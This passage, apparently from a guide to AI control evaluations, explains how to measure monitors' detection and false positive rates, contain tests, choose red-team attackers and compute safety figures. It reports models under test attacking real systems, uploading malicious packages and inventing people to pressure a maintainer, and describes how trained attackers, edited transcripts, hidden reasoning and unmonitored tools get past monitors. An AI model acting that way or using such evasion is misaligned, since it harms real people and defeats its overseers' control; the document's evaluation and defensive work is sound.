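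The honest runs can mislead too, usually because they are tidier or shorter than real work. Length matters a lot when a monitor judges each step separately. In BashArena, a monitor that wrongly flags just 0.08% of steps will flag about 4% of honest jobs at least once, because a job has about 50 steps:

1 − (1 − 0.0008)^50 ≈ 0.04

Suppose the company's monitor worked this way and flagged 2% of honest jobs in a test where each job took 50 steps. If real jobs take 200 steps and errors at different steps are independent, it will flag nearly 8% of them. That is almost 780 of the 10,000 weekly jobs, and the engineers have time for only 200. They would have to raise the threshold, and the detection rate from the test would no longer apply. The company can catch this before the evaluation by running the monitor on a week of real traffic and comparing the share of jobs it flags with the share it flags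 in the honest runs.

### Containing the test

A control evaluation tells a capable model to cause harm, so a leak in the test setting could lead to a real attack. In 2026 AISI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or systems. The incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target, but control evaluations use similar sandboxes and the same models.

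In AISI's case, staff had deliberately turned on the internet connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and adds one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the nine with Claude Mythos 5 already mentioned. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

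The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of receiving an alert on 28 July. The test itself had no monitor, so the alert came from AISI's general security monitoring. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. That can't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed. Still, an impossible task in a test like this is a safety problem as well as a scoring problem.

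Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in environments built by one outside partner. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

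Finding these cases afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, reported three incidents in July, and then came across a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It later scanned about 481 million. A record of which runs could reach the internet would have made that search much smaller.

A model may carry on attacking even when it has evidence that its targets are real. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated versions of the AISI exercise, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing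 so would harm real people. A model has still less reason to stop in a control evaluation, because the red team has told it to attack.

The setting therefore has to be safe however the model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model. Staff verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They confirm that the exercise has a solution. A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise watches the run and ends it if the model exceeds them.

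The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. If a model is told it has no internet access and then finds some, it has a reason to conclude that the access is fake.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening network access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends that testers use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

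A control evaluation needs a second set of safeguards to contain the test, separate from the ones being tested. To test whether an agent could get out of its sandbox, the company has to put that sandbox inside another one. The outer monitor also needs different instructions from the inner one. It should ignore a login flaw in the copied software, since the red team asked for it, but end the run if the agent tries to connect to anything outside the test setting. If a side task involves sending data away, the red team can provide a server to receive it, and the data should be fictional, like the customers.

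## Choosing the attacker

The invented company now has a safe place to run attacks, and its red team has to produce them. Suppose one engineer spends an afternoon writing instructions for the agent, and the monitor catches 99 of the 100 resulting attacks. This could mean the monitor is good or the attacker is bad. If the agent can't get its login flaw to work, or plants it so clumsily that any monitor would notice, the company's figures improve but its customers are no safer.

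Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation, which makes a model look weak in a capability evaluation, makes the safeguards look strong in a control evaluation. A developer hoping for a good result therefore has a reason to put less effort into elicitation.

### One monitor, four kinds of attack

In the AISI study mentioned earlier, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of attacker matters. They tested a former OpenAI production monitor, running on GPT-5.4 with a prompt that OpenAI supplied. The monitor read each transcript, including the agent's reasoning, after the agent had finished. The agent was Qwen 3.8 27B, which the researchers could train themselves because its weights are public.

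The researchers varied only the attack policy and tested each one on the same 30 tasks. The agent did cloud-computing work for an imaginary AI developer, and the side tasks weakened security controls in ways that could help a rogue deployment. An attack succeeded if it completed the side task, and the miss rate was the share of successful attacks that the monitor failed to flag. By that measure, the invented company's first test had a miss rate of 25%, because the monitor failed to flag ten of the 40 working flaws.

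| Attack policy | Miss rate at the lowest level of effort | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompts (two) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Improved prompts | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 20.8% |
| Edited transcripts | 18.7% | 23.0% |

AISI's blog post gives 0.2% as the low end of the range and the paper's abstract starts at 0.5%, but both are correct. The blog post gives the range across all the methods, and the 0.2% came from the simplest prompt. The abstract reports the increase from reinforcement learning alone, from 0.5% to 20.8%. That training started from a second prompt, which the researchers took from their earlier work and which produced the 0.5%.

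The 23% is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%. But the plausible range for either basic prompt stops below 2%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The invented company claims that a working flaw will reach customers in at most 1% of attempts. Suppose its monitor performed like this one and its engineers caught everything the monitor flagged. With the simplest prompt, the agent completed the side task in 79% of attempts and the monitor missed 0.2% of those, so about 0.16% of all attempts would get through, well below the limit. With the trained model and the same monitor, the figures are 83% and 20.8%, so about 17% would get through, which is 17 times the limit.

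Griffin and colleagues had little success improving their attacks for several weeks, and could easily have stopped before they found three separate ways past the monitor. The company's red team has only four weeks, which might not have been enough for Griffin's team.

No single attack policy was strongest everywhere. On one side task, the monitor missed 74% of the edited transcripts but none of the trained model's attacks. On another, it missed a third of the trained model's attacks but none of the edited transcripts. In a second setting, drawn from LinuxArena, the monitor never missed more than 0.7% of attacks by the trained model, which had practised only on the cloud-computing tasks. It missed up to 16.2% of the edited transcripts prepared for LinuxArena itself. An attacker reused from another evaluation may therefore be a weak test of the monitor.

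The 23% isn't an upper bound either. The researchers developed their attacks against substitute monitors, not the one they were testing, and their agent was less capable than the monitor, which is unusual for a frontier developer. On the other hand, a model judged whether the commands in the edited transcripts would still work, and nobody ran them, so some of those attacks might have failed in practice.

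### Five sources of attacks

Red teams also use human experts and model organisms (models that researchers train to be misaligned). The five sources differ a good deal in the resources they require and in what evaluators can learn from them.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Low | A real agent acts in a working environment, but under instructions it wouldn't get in deployment | Often weak at first, and better with more work on the prompt |
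| Model trained to attack | High, since it needs access to the weights and an automatic way to score attacks | As above, but training may add skills the deployed agent lacks | High when the training works |
| Human experts | High in skilled time and access | They show what people would try, which may not be what a model would try | Good at finding weaknesses nobody had thought of |
| Edited transcripts | Moderate | Low, because no agent took those exact actions | High |
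| Model organism | High | It misbehaves without being told to, but only because researchers trained it to | Varies, and may be low |

Training is less reliable than the table suggests. Griffin and colleagues' first reinforcement learning runs either taught the model nothing or made it worse. Once a run worked, about 5,500 practice attempts were enough to raise the miss rate from 0.5% to 5.1%.

With human experts, access can be a bigger obstacle than time. In the summer of 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could read the company's code, the monitors' prompts and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. A large company can pay for six person-weeks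 of work, but few would show outsiders so much.

Human red teams would have another limit even with more access. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* points out that agents may soon be better than people at producing attacks, and a monitor that stops the best human red team might then still miss an agent's attack.

Model organisms are useful when evaluators want bad behaviour that nobody has requested in the prompt. One example is the model that Anthropic trained to put bugs into code, which its audit missed and its monitoring caught. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes others, trained to perform badly unless their input contained a password. Researchers could use the password to confirm that a model still had the ability it was hiding. They call these models an imperfect proxy because a scheming model would underperform in pursuit of some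 goal, whereas these had only learned to respond to the password.

It makes sense to start with the attacker that takes the least work to build. If a prompted model gets more attacks past the safeguards than the safety claim allows, the claim is refuted and the red team can stop. Attackers that take more work are needed only when the safeguards seem to be passing.

### Why the attacks stand in for real ones

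Even a very strong attacker may not behave as a misaligned agent would. In AISI's study, the attacks came from altered instructions, extra training or editing, none of which the deployed agent would have. The attacks took place in a test environment, and the researchers had chosen the harm in advance. Any of these differences could raise or lower the miss rate.

Models prompted to attack often mention a "side task" in their reasoning, although the monitor sees no request for one. Monitors tend to notice this and quote the phrase when they flag the transcript. A real attacker would have no reason to use the phrase, so the measured detection rate is too high. Other traces of the attack instructions made attacks less likely to be caught, and the researchers hadn't foreseen all of these effects.

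Griffin and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a separate "legitimacy argument" to explain why results on artificial attacks support a conclusion about deployment. A developer that measured both 0.5% and 23%, and accepted the lower figure, would have to argue that the basic prompt better represented a real attack. Even if every attack policy gave less than 0.5%, the developer would have to argue that no stronger policy was available. Developers rarely make these arguments explicitly. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly argues that detection figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

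The invented company could at least begin such an argument, because its attacker is the model it will deploy and the side task is the harm named in its claim. It could also mix the red team's login flaws with accidental ones from its old code and see whether engineers can tell them apart. This would give a sceptic something specific to dispute, though it wouldn't prove that a real attack would look the same.

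A developer needs the argument mainly to claim that its safeguards are good. An attack that gets through reveals a weakness the developer can fix, even if nobody knows how likely a real agent is to exploit it. AISI found vulnerabilities in every version of an Anthropic coding monitor that it tested, and Anthropic improved the monitor in response.

### Assuming the worst

Many developers try to get round the problem by giving the attacker more advantages than a real one would probably have. They reason that safeguards which survive this test will survive deployment, so they treat the measured miss rate as an upper bound on the true one.

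Evaluators can make a conservative choice by attacking with a version of the model that has had little training to refuse. If they count refusals as failed attacks, the safeguards look better than they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which the company used in a capability evaluation about covert influence campaigns. A similar variant would suit a control evaluation. A scheming model wouldn't refuse to carry out its own plan, so this choice is rarely too pessimistic.

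Hiding the attacker's reasoning from the monitor is a bigger assumption. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a fully hidden scratchpad in SHADE-Arena and called the result an "approximate upper bound" on what the model could do there. METR doubted this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), because further training would probably have produced higher scores. The objection is sound, since hiding the reasoning deprives the monitor of evidence but doesn't make the model any better at disguising its actions. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported.

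Hiding the attacker's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help the attacker. After Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, Anthropic ran its offline monitoring on the record of the incident. Griffin and colleagues report that the monitoring flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A red team that wants an upper bound should test with and without access to the reasoning and report the worse result.

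An upper bound is most informative when the safeguards pass. If the company's red team hides the agent's reasoning and gets a working flaw to customers in fewer than 1% of attempts, the safeguards have passed a harder test than the claim required. A failure is harder to interpret. If 6% of attacks get through with the reasoning hidden and 0.5% with it visible, the company's claim holds only while the agent's reasoning stays visible and informative, and the company should add that condition to the claim.

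Whether that is a safe condition depends on the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* assumed that a model could decide when to underperform without reasoning about it in words, but described this assumption as probably over-conservative for the systems of 2025. METR had preliminary evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with reasoning turned off. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that monitorability has also declined faster in some respects than AISI anticipated. The assumption may therefore be about right for later models.

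A bound is too pessimistic to use when the result depends on an advantage that no deployed agent could have. AISI raises this doubt about its own automated attacker, which adapts its attacks to the monitor in ways a deployed agent couldn't. A test that every monitor fails also doesn't help a company choose between two monitors.

Griffin and colleagues describe a trade-off in how many advantages a red team gives its attacker. Giving more makes it easier for the developer to dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic, but giving fewer makes it hard to show that the test was conservative. The company can limit the first problem by agreeing on the advantages before the test, as it did with its 1% limit.

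Some common assumptions in control evaluations favour the safeguards. *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* notes, for example, that the evaluations typically use attackers that don't choose when to attack.

### Attackers that hold back

An attacker may also be weak because it is sandbagging. A scheming model has a motive to do this in a control evaluation, since a developer that believes its safeguards are strong may give the model more freedom.

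Sandbagging and poor elicitation are hard to tell apart from the results alone. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough that it would never do so in testing, but often enough that it would do so at least once in a larger deployment. The model did badly, but Anthropic judged it "clearly under-elicited" and said it had no confidence in the value of the results.

*Red vs Blue, but for Evals* ranks elicitation methods by how hard they would be for a model to resist. Prompting is the easiest to resist, because a model that recognises the test can deliberately do worse. Reinforcement learning is harder to resist because it rewards successful attacks, so the model would have to consistently hold back its best ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the behaviour, is harder still. To resist it, the model would need to steer its own training, which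 the post describes as a remote concern.

Training the attacker isn't always possible, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable score and fine-tuning needs good examples. For harms such as manipulating people over a long period, a red team may have neither. The company doesn't have this problem, since a program can score a login flaw in seconds.

Training can also go too far and teach a model something it could never have done on its own. The post's author thinks this is uncommon, because fine-tuning involves far less training than came before it and mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Still, managers facing an expensive decision may object that the model can attack well only because the red team trained it to. The company's claim explicitly allows for extra training, which should settle that dispute in advance.

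METR's criticism of Anthropic in March 2026 was about this kind of elicitation. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR replied that the evidence about the model's ability to disguise its reasoning was limited and didn't rely on strong methods such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim but agreed that the overall risk was very low. AISI's later results support the criticism, since training turned a model that almost never got past the monitor into one that did so in a fifth of its successful attacks. Anthropic has since used reinforcement learning to test a control monitor, as described in its September system card for Opus 5.5.

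Direct tests for sandbagging give fairly weak evidence. Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that were associated with recognising a test or refusing a request, then gave the model two sets of questions about laboratory biology. Its scores didn't change significantly. However, in a different test that used this kind of suppression, the model still often showed internal signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model might also show its knowledge of biology but hide its skill at sabotage.

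For now, poor elicitation is probably the more common problem. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* observes that current models are more likely to exaggerate their work than to conceal what they can do.

### Judging whether the attacker was strong enough

Readers can ask the following questions about any published control evaluation. If the developer doesn't answer one, it is safest to assume the answer is unfavourable.

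1. Was the attacking model at least as capable as the agent the developer will deploy? If not, a low miss rate reveals little about the deployed agent.
2. How often did the attacker complete the side task, whether or not the monitor flagged it? If it rarely did, the monitor faced mostly failed attacks.
3. How often did the model refuse? The developer should report refusals separately and not count them as successes for the safeguards.
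4. Did the red team use more than one source of attacks, and did it train a model for at least one of them? Results for each source and side task are more useful than an average.
5. Was the miss rate still rising when the red team stopped? If so, the highest figure is only a minimum for what a stronger attacker could achieve.
6. How long did the red team work, and what did it know about the safeguards? A few days without sight of the monitor's instructions makes for a weak test.
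7. Did the red team develop its attacks for this setting, or reuse them from another?
8. Could the attacker choose when to attack, including not attacking at all?
9. Did somebody read the transcripts for traces of the attacker's instructions that would have given it away?
10. What evidence is there that the model was trying its hardest? A check for sandbagging on unrelated questions is weaker evidence than a result that stays the same after the red team has trained the model to attack.
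11. Which assumptions favoured the attacker, and what was the result without them?
12. Does the developer explain why these attacks are a reasonable stand-in for real ones, in enough detail for somebody to disagree?

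## Calculating the result

By the end of its four weeks, the company's red team has a folder of transcripts, each with a suspicion score and a record of whether the login flaw worked. Turning these into a result takes only a little arithmetic, but it is easy to divide by the wrong number. (The company's figures in this section are invented, like the company.)

### Three rates

detection rate = harmful attempts flagged ÷ all harmful attempts

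false positive rate = honest runs flagged ÷ all honest runs

stealth success rate = attempts that complete the side task unflagged ÷ all harmful attempts

The company's first test produced these counts from 100 attempts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw works | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Flaw doesn't work | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The detection rate is therefore 75%, and the stealth success rate is 10%. If a developer publishes all four inner cells, readers can calculate any other rate they need.

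Evaluators have to decide what counts as a flag before calculating the result. A monitor that judges single actions gives many verdicts on each transcript, so evaluators need a rule for combining them. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) counted a transcript as detected if the auditing model called at least one action malicious or at least three suspicious. Requiring only two suspicious actions could have raised both the detection rate and the false positive rate, with no change to the model.

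Sometimes a monitor gives no verdict. In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) had a small open-weight model reproduce known software vulnerabilities in a sealed container while it pursued a harmless hidden side task, such as writing a marker file. Other small models acted as monitors. In an early trial, one monitor returned no usable score for at least 87% of the runs it was shown. Leaving those runs out would mean judging the monitor only on the few it scored. In the company's system, a transcript without a score would never reach an engineer, so the evaluators should count it as unflagged.

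### When the agent fails by itself

A low stealth success rate can mean that the monitor is good or that the agent is bad at the side task. Splitting the rate in two shows which:

stealth success rate = share of attempts that complete the side task × share of those that the monitor misses

For the company, the stealth success rate is 40% × 25% = 10%. If next year's agent produces a working flaw in 90% of attempts and the monitor still misses a quarter of them, the rate will more than double to 22.5%. The company will have lost most of the protection it got from the agent's failures to produce a working flaw.

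Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on about 200 task pairs adapted from a setting that Redwood Research had shared. The model completed the side task in 69 of them, and the company's current monitor flagged 93% of those, for a stealth success rate of roughly 2.4%. If the model had completed every side task and the monitor had still flagged 93%, the rate would have been 7%. That figure is only a rough guide, since the side tasks the model failed may also be harder to hide.

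An agent that fails to complete its attacks can also make a monitor look worse. Chally and Jenish told their agent to write a marker file in 75 runs, and it did so every time. In another 75 runs, they told it to copy data into an innocent-looking file, and it succeeded in only 37. The monitor had no completed attack to find in the other 38, but the usual formula counts each unflagged run as a miss. Chally and Jenish point out that without completion rates, nobody can tell whether the monitor missed attacks or the red team failed to carry them out.

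The choice of denominator matters even more when the attacker can decline to attack. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when it was confident of escaping notice. With the most cautious prompt, the model attempted the side task in only one of SHADE-Arena's 17 task pairs, and about 35% of those attempts succeeded unnoticed. If every pair had the same number of runs, that would be about 2% of all runs. The 35% is the better measure of what happens once a model decides to attack, because the 2% partly reflects how seldom it chose to.

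### From review budget to threshold

The detection rate of a monitor that gives scores depends on the score at which it raises a flag. The company's engineers can check 200 tasks a week, or 2% of the total. Real attacks should be very rare, so nearly all flagged tasks will be honest ones, and the threshold has to keep the false positive rate to about 2%.

To set the threshold, the company runs the monitor on honest tasks, ranks them by score and finds the score that only the top 2% reach. It then applies that threshold to the red team's attacks. The share of attacks flagged is the detection rate at a 2% false positive rate, and the company should report the two figures together.

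Two monitors are hard to compare unless they have the same false positive rate. One version of the system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* caught 81.5% of unsafe transcripts and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Another caught 72.8% and flagged 5.9% of safe ones, while its auditing model wrote less than a third as much text. On 10,000 honest tasks, the two versions would produce 1,180 and 590 flags. The invented company would have to make either version flag fewer transcripts before using it, then measure its detection rate again.

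A monitor that uses only a few distinct scores may have no threshold that catches attacks within the false positive budget. Chally and Jenish's original monitor used only seven scores, and gave the highest to 19 attacks but also to 11 of 75 honest runs. Any threshold low enough to flag an attack therefore flagged at least 14.7% of honest runs, so the monitor could flag nothing at a 2% false positive budget.

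The cause was partly the prompt, which described bands of scores, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for clearly unrelated behaviour. When the researchers kept the scale but described the levels in words, the lowest usable false positive rate fell to 4%. Across eight monitors, the lowest usable rate ranged from 4% to 98.7% with the numerical bands and never exceeded 5.3% without them. These monitors were fairly weak, and a stronger one may spread its scores better, but checking for ties takes only minutes.

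The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary measure, would not have revealed the problem because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag thousands of tasks a week. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counting half. It is better to compare the monitor with checking tasks at random, which catches 2% of attacks at a 2% budget. The original monitor caught 1.7% when ties were broken at random.

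The number of honest runs also limits the threshold. With 40 honest runs, the company can't observe a false positive rate between zero and 2.5%, so it needs at least 50 to observe 2%. Even the 200 in the first test are rather few, because the monitor's four flags among them are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%, or between 55 and 500 flags a week.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that statisticians had worked out minimum sample sizes for limiting false alarms before anyone monitored language models. If the company sets its threshold just above the highest score in its honest runs, it needs 149 such runs to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 2%. This is because a monitor with a 2% false positive rate would have less than a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049).

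### From the monitor to the engineer

Suppose the company moves most of its engineers to other work, and those who remain can read only five transcripts a week. It raises the threshold so that the monitor flags 100 of the 10,000 tasks, or 1%. It then adds a second model, which discards 95% of the flagged transcripts and passes on the five that look worst. Meanwhile, a few teams have started running the agent through a tool that isn't connected to the monitor.

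An attack now has to survive four steps before anyone catches it:

| Step | What has to happen | Rate | Attacks remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 900 |
| Monitor | It flags the attack | 93% | 837 |
| Filter | It passes the flag on | 80% | 670 |
| Engineer | The engineer recognises the attack | 95% | 636 |

0.90 × 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64

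The chain catches about 64% of attempts and misses 36%, although no single step loses more than 20%. If the company announced only that its monitor detects 93% of attacks, the statement would be true but very misleading. Suppose the agent produces a working flaw in 40% of attempts, as it did in the first test, and the chain catches working and broken flaws equally often. Then a working flaw would reach customers in nearly 15% of attempts, compared with the 1% allowed under the company's claim.

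A better monitor would hardly help, because even one that flagged every attack it read would raise the total only to 68%. Removing the filter would raise it to about 80%, but the engineers would have to read 100 transcripts a week instead of five. The 95% figure for the engineers may also be optimistic, since people who read nothing but false alarms for months tend to become less careful.

The invented chain resembles Anthropic's monitoring in April 2026. Its monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read, a second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers reviewed around 50 cases a week. Anthropic tested some of these parts separately, but did not test the whole pipeline with transcripts written to deceive it. Anthropic also regularly changed the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on detection.

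Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate applies to the attacks that the previous step passed on. For example, the company might have tested its filter on blatant attacks, but the monitor also passes on borderline ones, which the filter is more likely to discard. The company can avoid this problem by mixing the red team's attacks into a week of ordinary work and measuring the share that an engineer recognises. That share replaces the last three rates, and it also replaces coverage if the attacks are placed everywhere the agent works.

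The coverage figure also assumes that the agent doesn't seek out unmonitored work. If the company's agent always attacked through the unconnected tool, the chain would catch none of its attacks. Anthropic made a similar assumption when it treated gaps in its coverage as a fixed reduction in the detection rate. It accepted that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them.

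### Small samples

Suppose the 80% for the filter came from a test in which it passed four of five planted attacks on to the next stage. Anthropic's test of its own second stage had the same result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, is about 28% to 99%. If the other rates are unchanged, the whole chain could catch anywhere from 23% to 79% of attacks.

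Many people learn to calculate such an interval as

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of attempts. For four out of five, this gives 45% to 115%, which is impossible. For no misses in 100 attempts it gives exactly 0% to 0%, as if the company could be certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the method, which depends on the central limit theorem, is unreliable for small evaluations. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is 38% to 96% here. The wider range of 28% to 99% is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which errs on the side of caution.

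If a safety measure's true miss rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 attempts is (1 − *p*)^100. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A result of no misses is therefore consistent with a miss rate of about 3%, and isn't enough to show that the rate is 1% or lower.

The company needs 299 attempts without a stealth success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, or 473 attempts if it allows for one. It should choose between these plans before it starts, because otherwise the red team will be under pressure to keep running attempts after a stealth success until the figures look good again.

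These numbers assume that each attempt gives new information. The company's 100 attempts were really five attempts at each of 20 bugs, and an agent that succeeds once on a bug with messy login code will probably succeed there again. A standard adjustment divides the number of attempts by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the number of attempts per task and *r* measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *k* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the 100 attempts are worth about 33 independent ones. If all five attempts at a bug always had the same outcome, they would be worth only 20, and no misses would allow a miss rate of 14%. Running each task another 50 times would barely help. The red team needs more tasks.

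Chally and Jenish dealt with this by resampling whole tasks. The company could do the same by drawing 20 bugs at random from its list, allowing repeats, and calculating the stealth success rate from all the attempts at those bugs. It would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In Chally and Jenish's study, the interval for how much a monitor gained from reading the agent's reasoning was about 0.47 wide on the AUC scale with ten tasks, and 0.24 wide with 25.

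Resampling doesn't help when there were no misses, because every draw will also have none. It can also be unreliable with very few tasks. In that case the company can treat each task as a single trial, which is crude but safe.

All these intervals cover only sampling error, which is how much the result would vary by chance if the company repeated the test with the same kind of tasks, attacker and monitor. They don't account for the choice of attacker, which mattered far more than chance in Griffin and colleagues' study, or for the possibility that the honest runs were too tidy or the monitor has changed since the test.

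The interval also becomes too narrow if the company tries ten thresholds or prompts on the same attacks and reports the best result, because some of the apparent improvement will be luck. It is better to choose the settings on one set of tasks and measure the result on another.

### Three attempts instead of one

So far the calculation has been about a single attack. When harm is reversible, catching one of several attacks may be enough. With the invented chain, the chance that three independent attempts all escape is

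0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. But an agent that has found a kind of attack the monitor doesn't recognise may use it all three times. If the attempts share one blind spot in this way, they all escape or the chain catches them all, and the chance that all three escape stays near 36%.

The truth will usually lie somewhere in between. Suppose the agent does all its work either through the connected tools or through the unconnected one, with a 10% chance of the latter, and the other steps succeed or fail independently each time. When the monitor does read the work, each attempt has about a 29% chance of escaping. The chance that all three escape is then

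0.10 + 0.90 × 0.29³ ≈ 0.12

which is more than twice the independent figure. After ten attempts, the independent calculation gives about one chance in 25,000, while this one still gives 10%. More attempts can never reduce it below the share of cases in which the monitor isn't reading.

If some kinds of attack are easier to catch than others, and the agent keeps to one kind, multiplying the average miss rate by itself always makes the safeguards look better than they are. Such differences are common. Anthropic's monitor, for example, caught most kinds of attack but missed almost all attacks that used the best strategy a METR red-teamer had found.

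The red team can test for shared blind spots by sorting its attacks by type and calculating a detection rate for each. If the monitor catches 60% to 70% of every type, repetition should help roughly as much as the calculation assuming independence predicts. If it catches every attack of some types and none of the others, the average might still be 64%, but repetition would hardly help.

### Would a model that attacks once attack again?

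In April 2026, Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. Its 63% figure isn't enough to tell whether this is true, because it includes cases in which the model never attacks.

A fairer test leaves those cases out and lets the rate vary. If a model has many opportunities and a small, independent chance of attacking at each, the number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution. Let *m* be the average number of attacks over the period in question. The chance of exactly one attack is *m*e^(−*m*) and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). Dividing the two gives

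chance of exactly one attack, given at least one = *m* ÷ (e^*m* − 1)

The last column of the table applies the invented chain, with its 64% chance of catching each attack independently.

| Average number of attacks (*m*) | Chance of at least one | Chance of exactly one, given at least one | Chance that all escape, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 95% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 77% | 31% |
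| 1 | 63% | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 86% | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 16% | 10% |

If there is at least one attack, the chance that there is exactly one falls below half only when *m* is above about 1.26. Anthropic's argument therefore works for a model that is fairly inclined to attack, but not for one that would attack very rarely. The argument gets stronger over longer periods, since a model that averages 0.1 attacks a month will average 1.2 in a year. By then, though, the company may have gone months without noticing the first attack.

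The company can put a limit on the danger without knowing *m*. If the chain catches each attack independently with probability *d*, the chance that the agent attacks at least once and nobody ever catches it is

e^(−*md*) − e^(−*m*)

With *d* at 64%, this probability is at most about one in six, and it peaks when *m* is about 1.24. The chain would probably catch at least one attack by an agent much more inclined to attack, and a much less inclined agent would probably never attack. This limit is more useful than the 63%, but it also depends on the attacks not sharing a blind spot.

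Another of Anthropic's reasons for expecting repeated attacks is that the model probably couldn't control its rate of attack precisely enough to attack just once. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and ran each version of the test 4,000 times, so an accurate model would have taken the action about 40 times. Mythos Preview took it 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, and twice when the prompt only contained a random string. In the more realistic versions, Mythos Preview and two earlier models never took the action.

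The result is good evidence that these models can't follow a plan to attack rarely. But a model could have a low *m* without such a plan, for example if it attacks only in response to an unusual combination of circumstances that comes up once a year. Anthropic describes this kind of misalignment elsewhere in its assessment and considers it harder for an audit to find.

Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview was poor at choosing when to attack. The cautious prompts that helped it in SHADE-Arena led it to choose the wrong tasks in the other setting and made its attempts there less successful. Anthropic also thought that the model would usually fail to exploit the monitors' known weaknesses. Both points suggest that the monitors would have a reasonable chance of catching each attack, but not that a second attack is any more likely. Anthropic makes an exception for an attack that changes the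 model's weights or prompts in a way that discourages later attacks.

A better defence of the argument starts from uncertainty about *m*. Suppose *m* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5. If the model attacks at all, *m* is probably 5, and the chance that it attacks exactly once is only about 11%. But if there is a 99% chance that *m* is 0.1 and a 1% chance that it is 5, the figure rises to 86%. Anthropic's audits and its experience using the model are meant to rule out a strong inclination to attack. The more successfully they do this, the more likely it is that any attack will be the only one.

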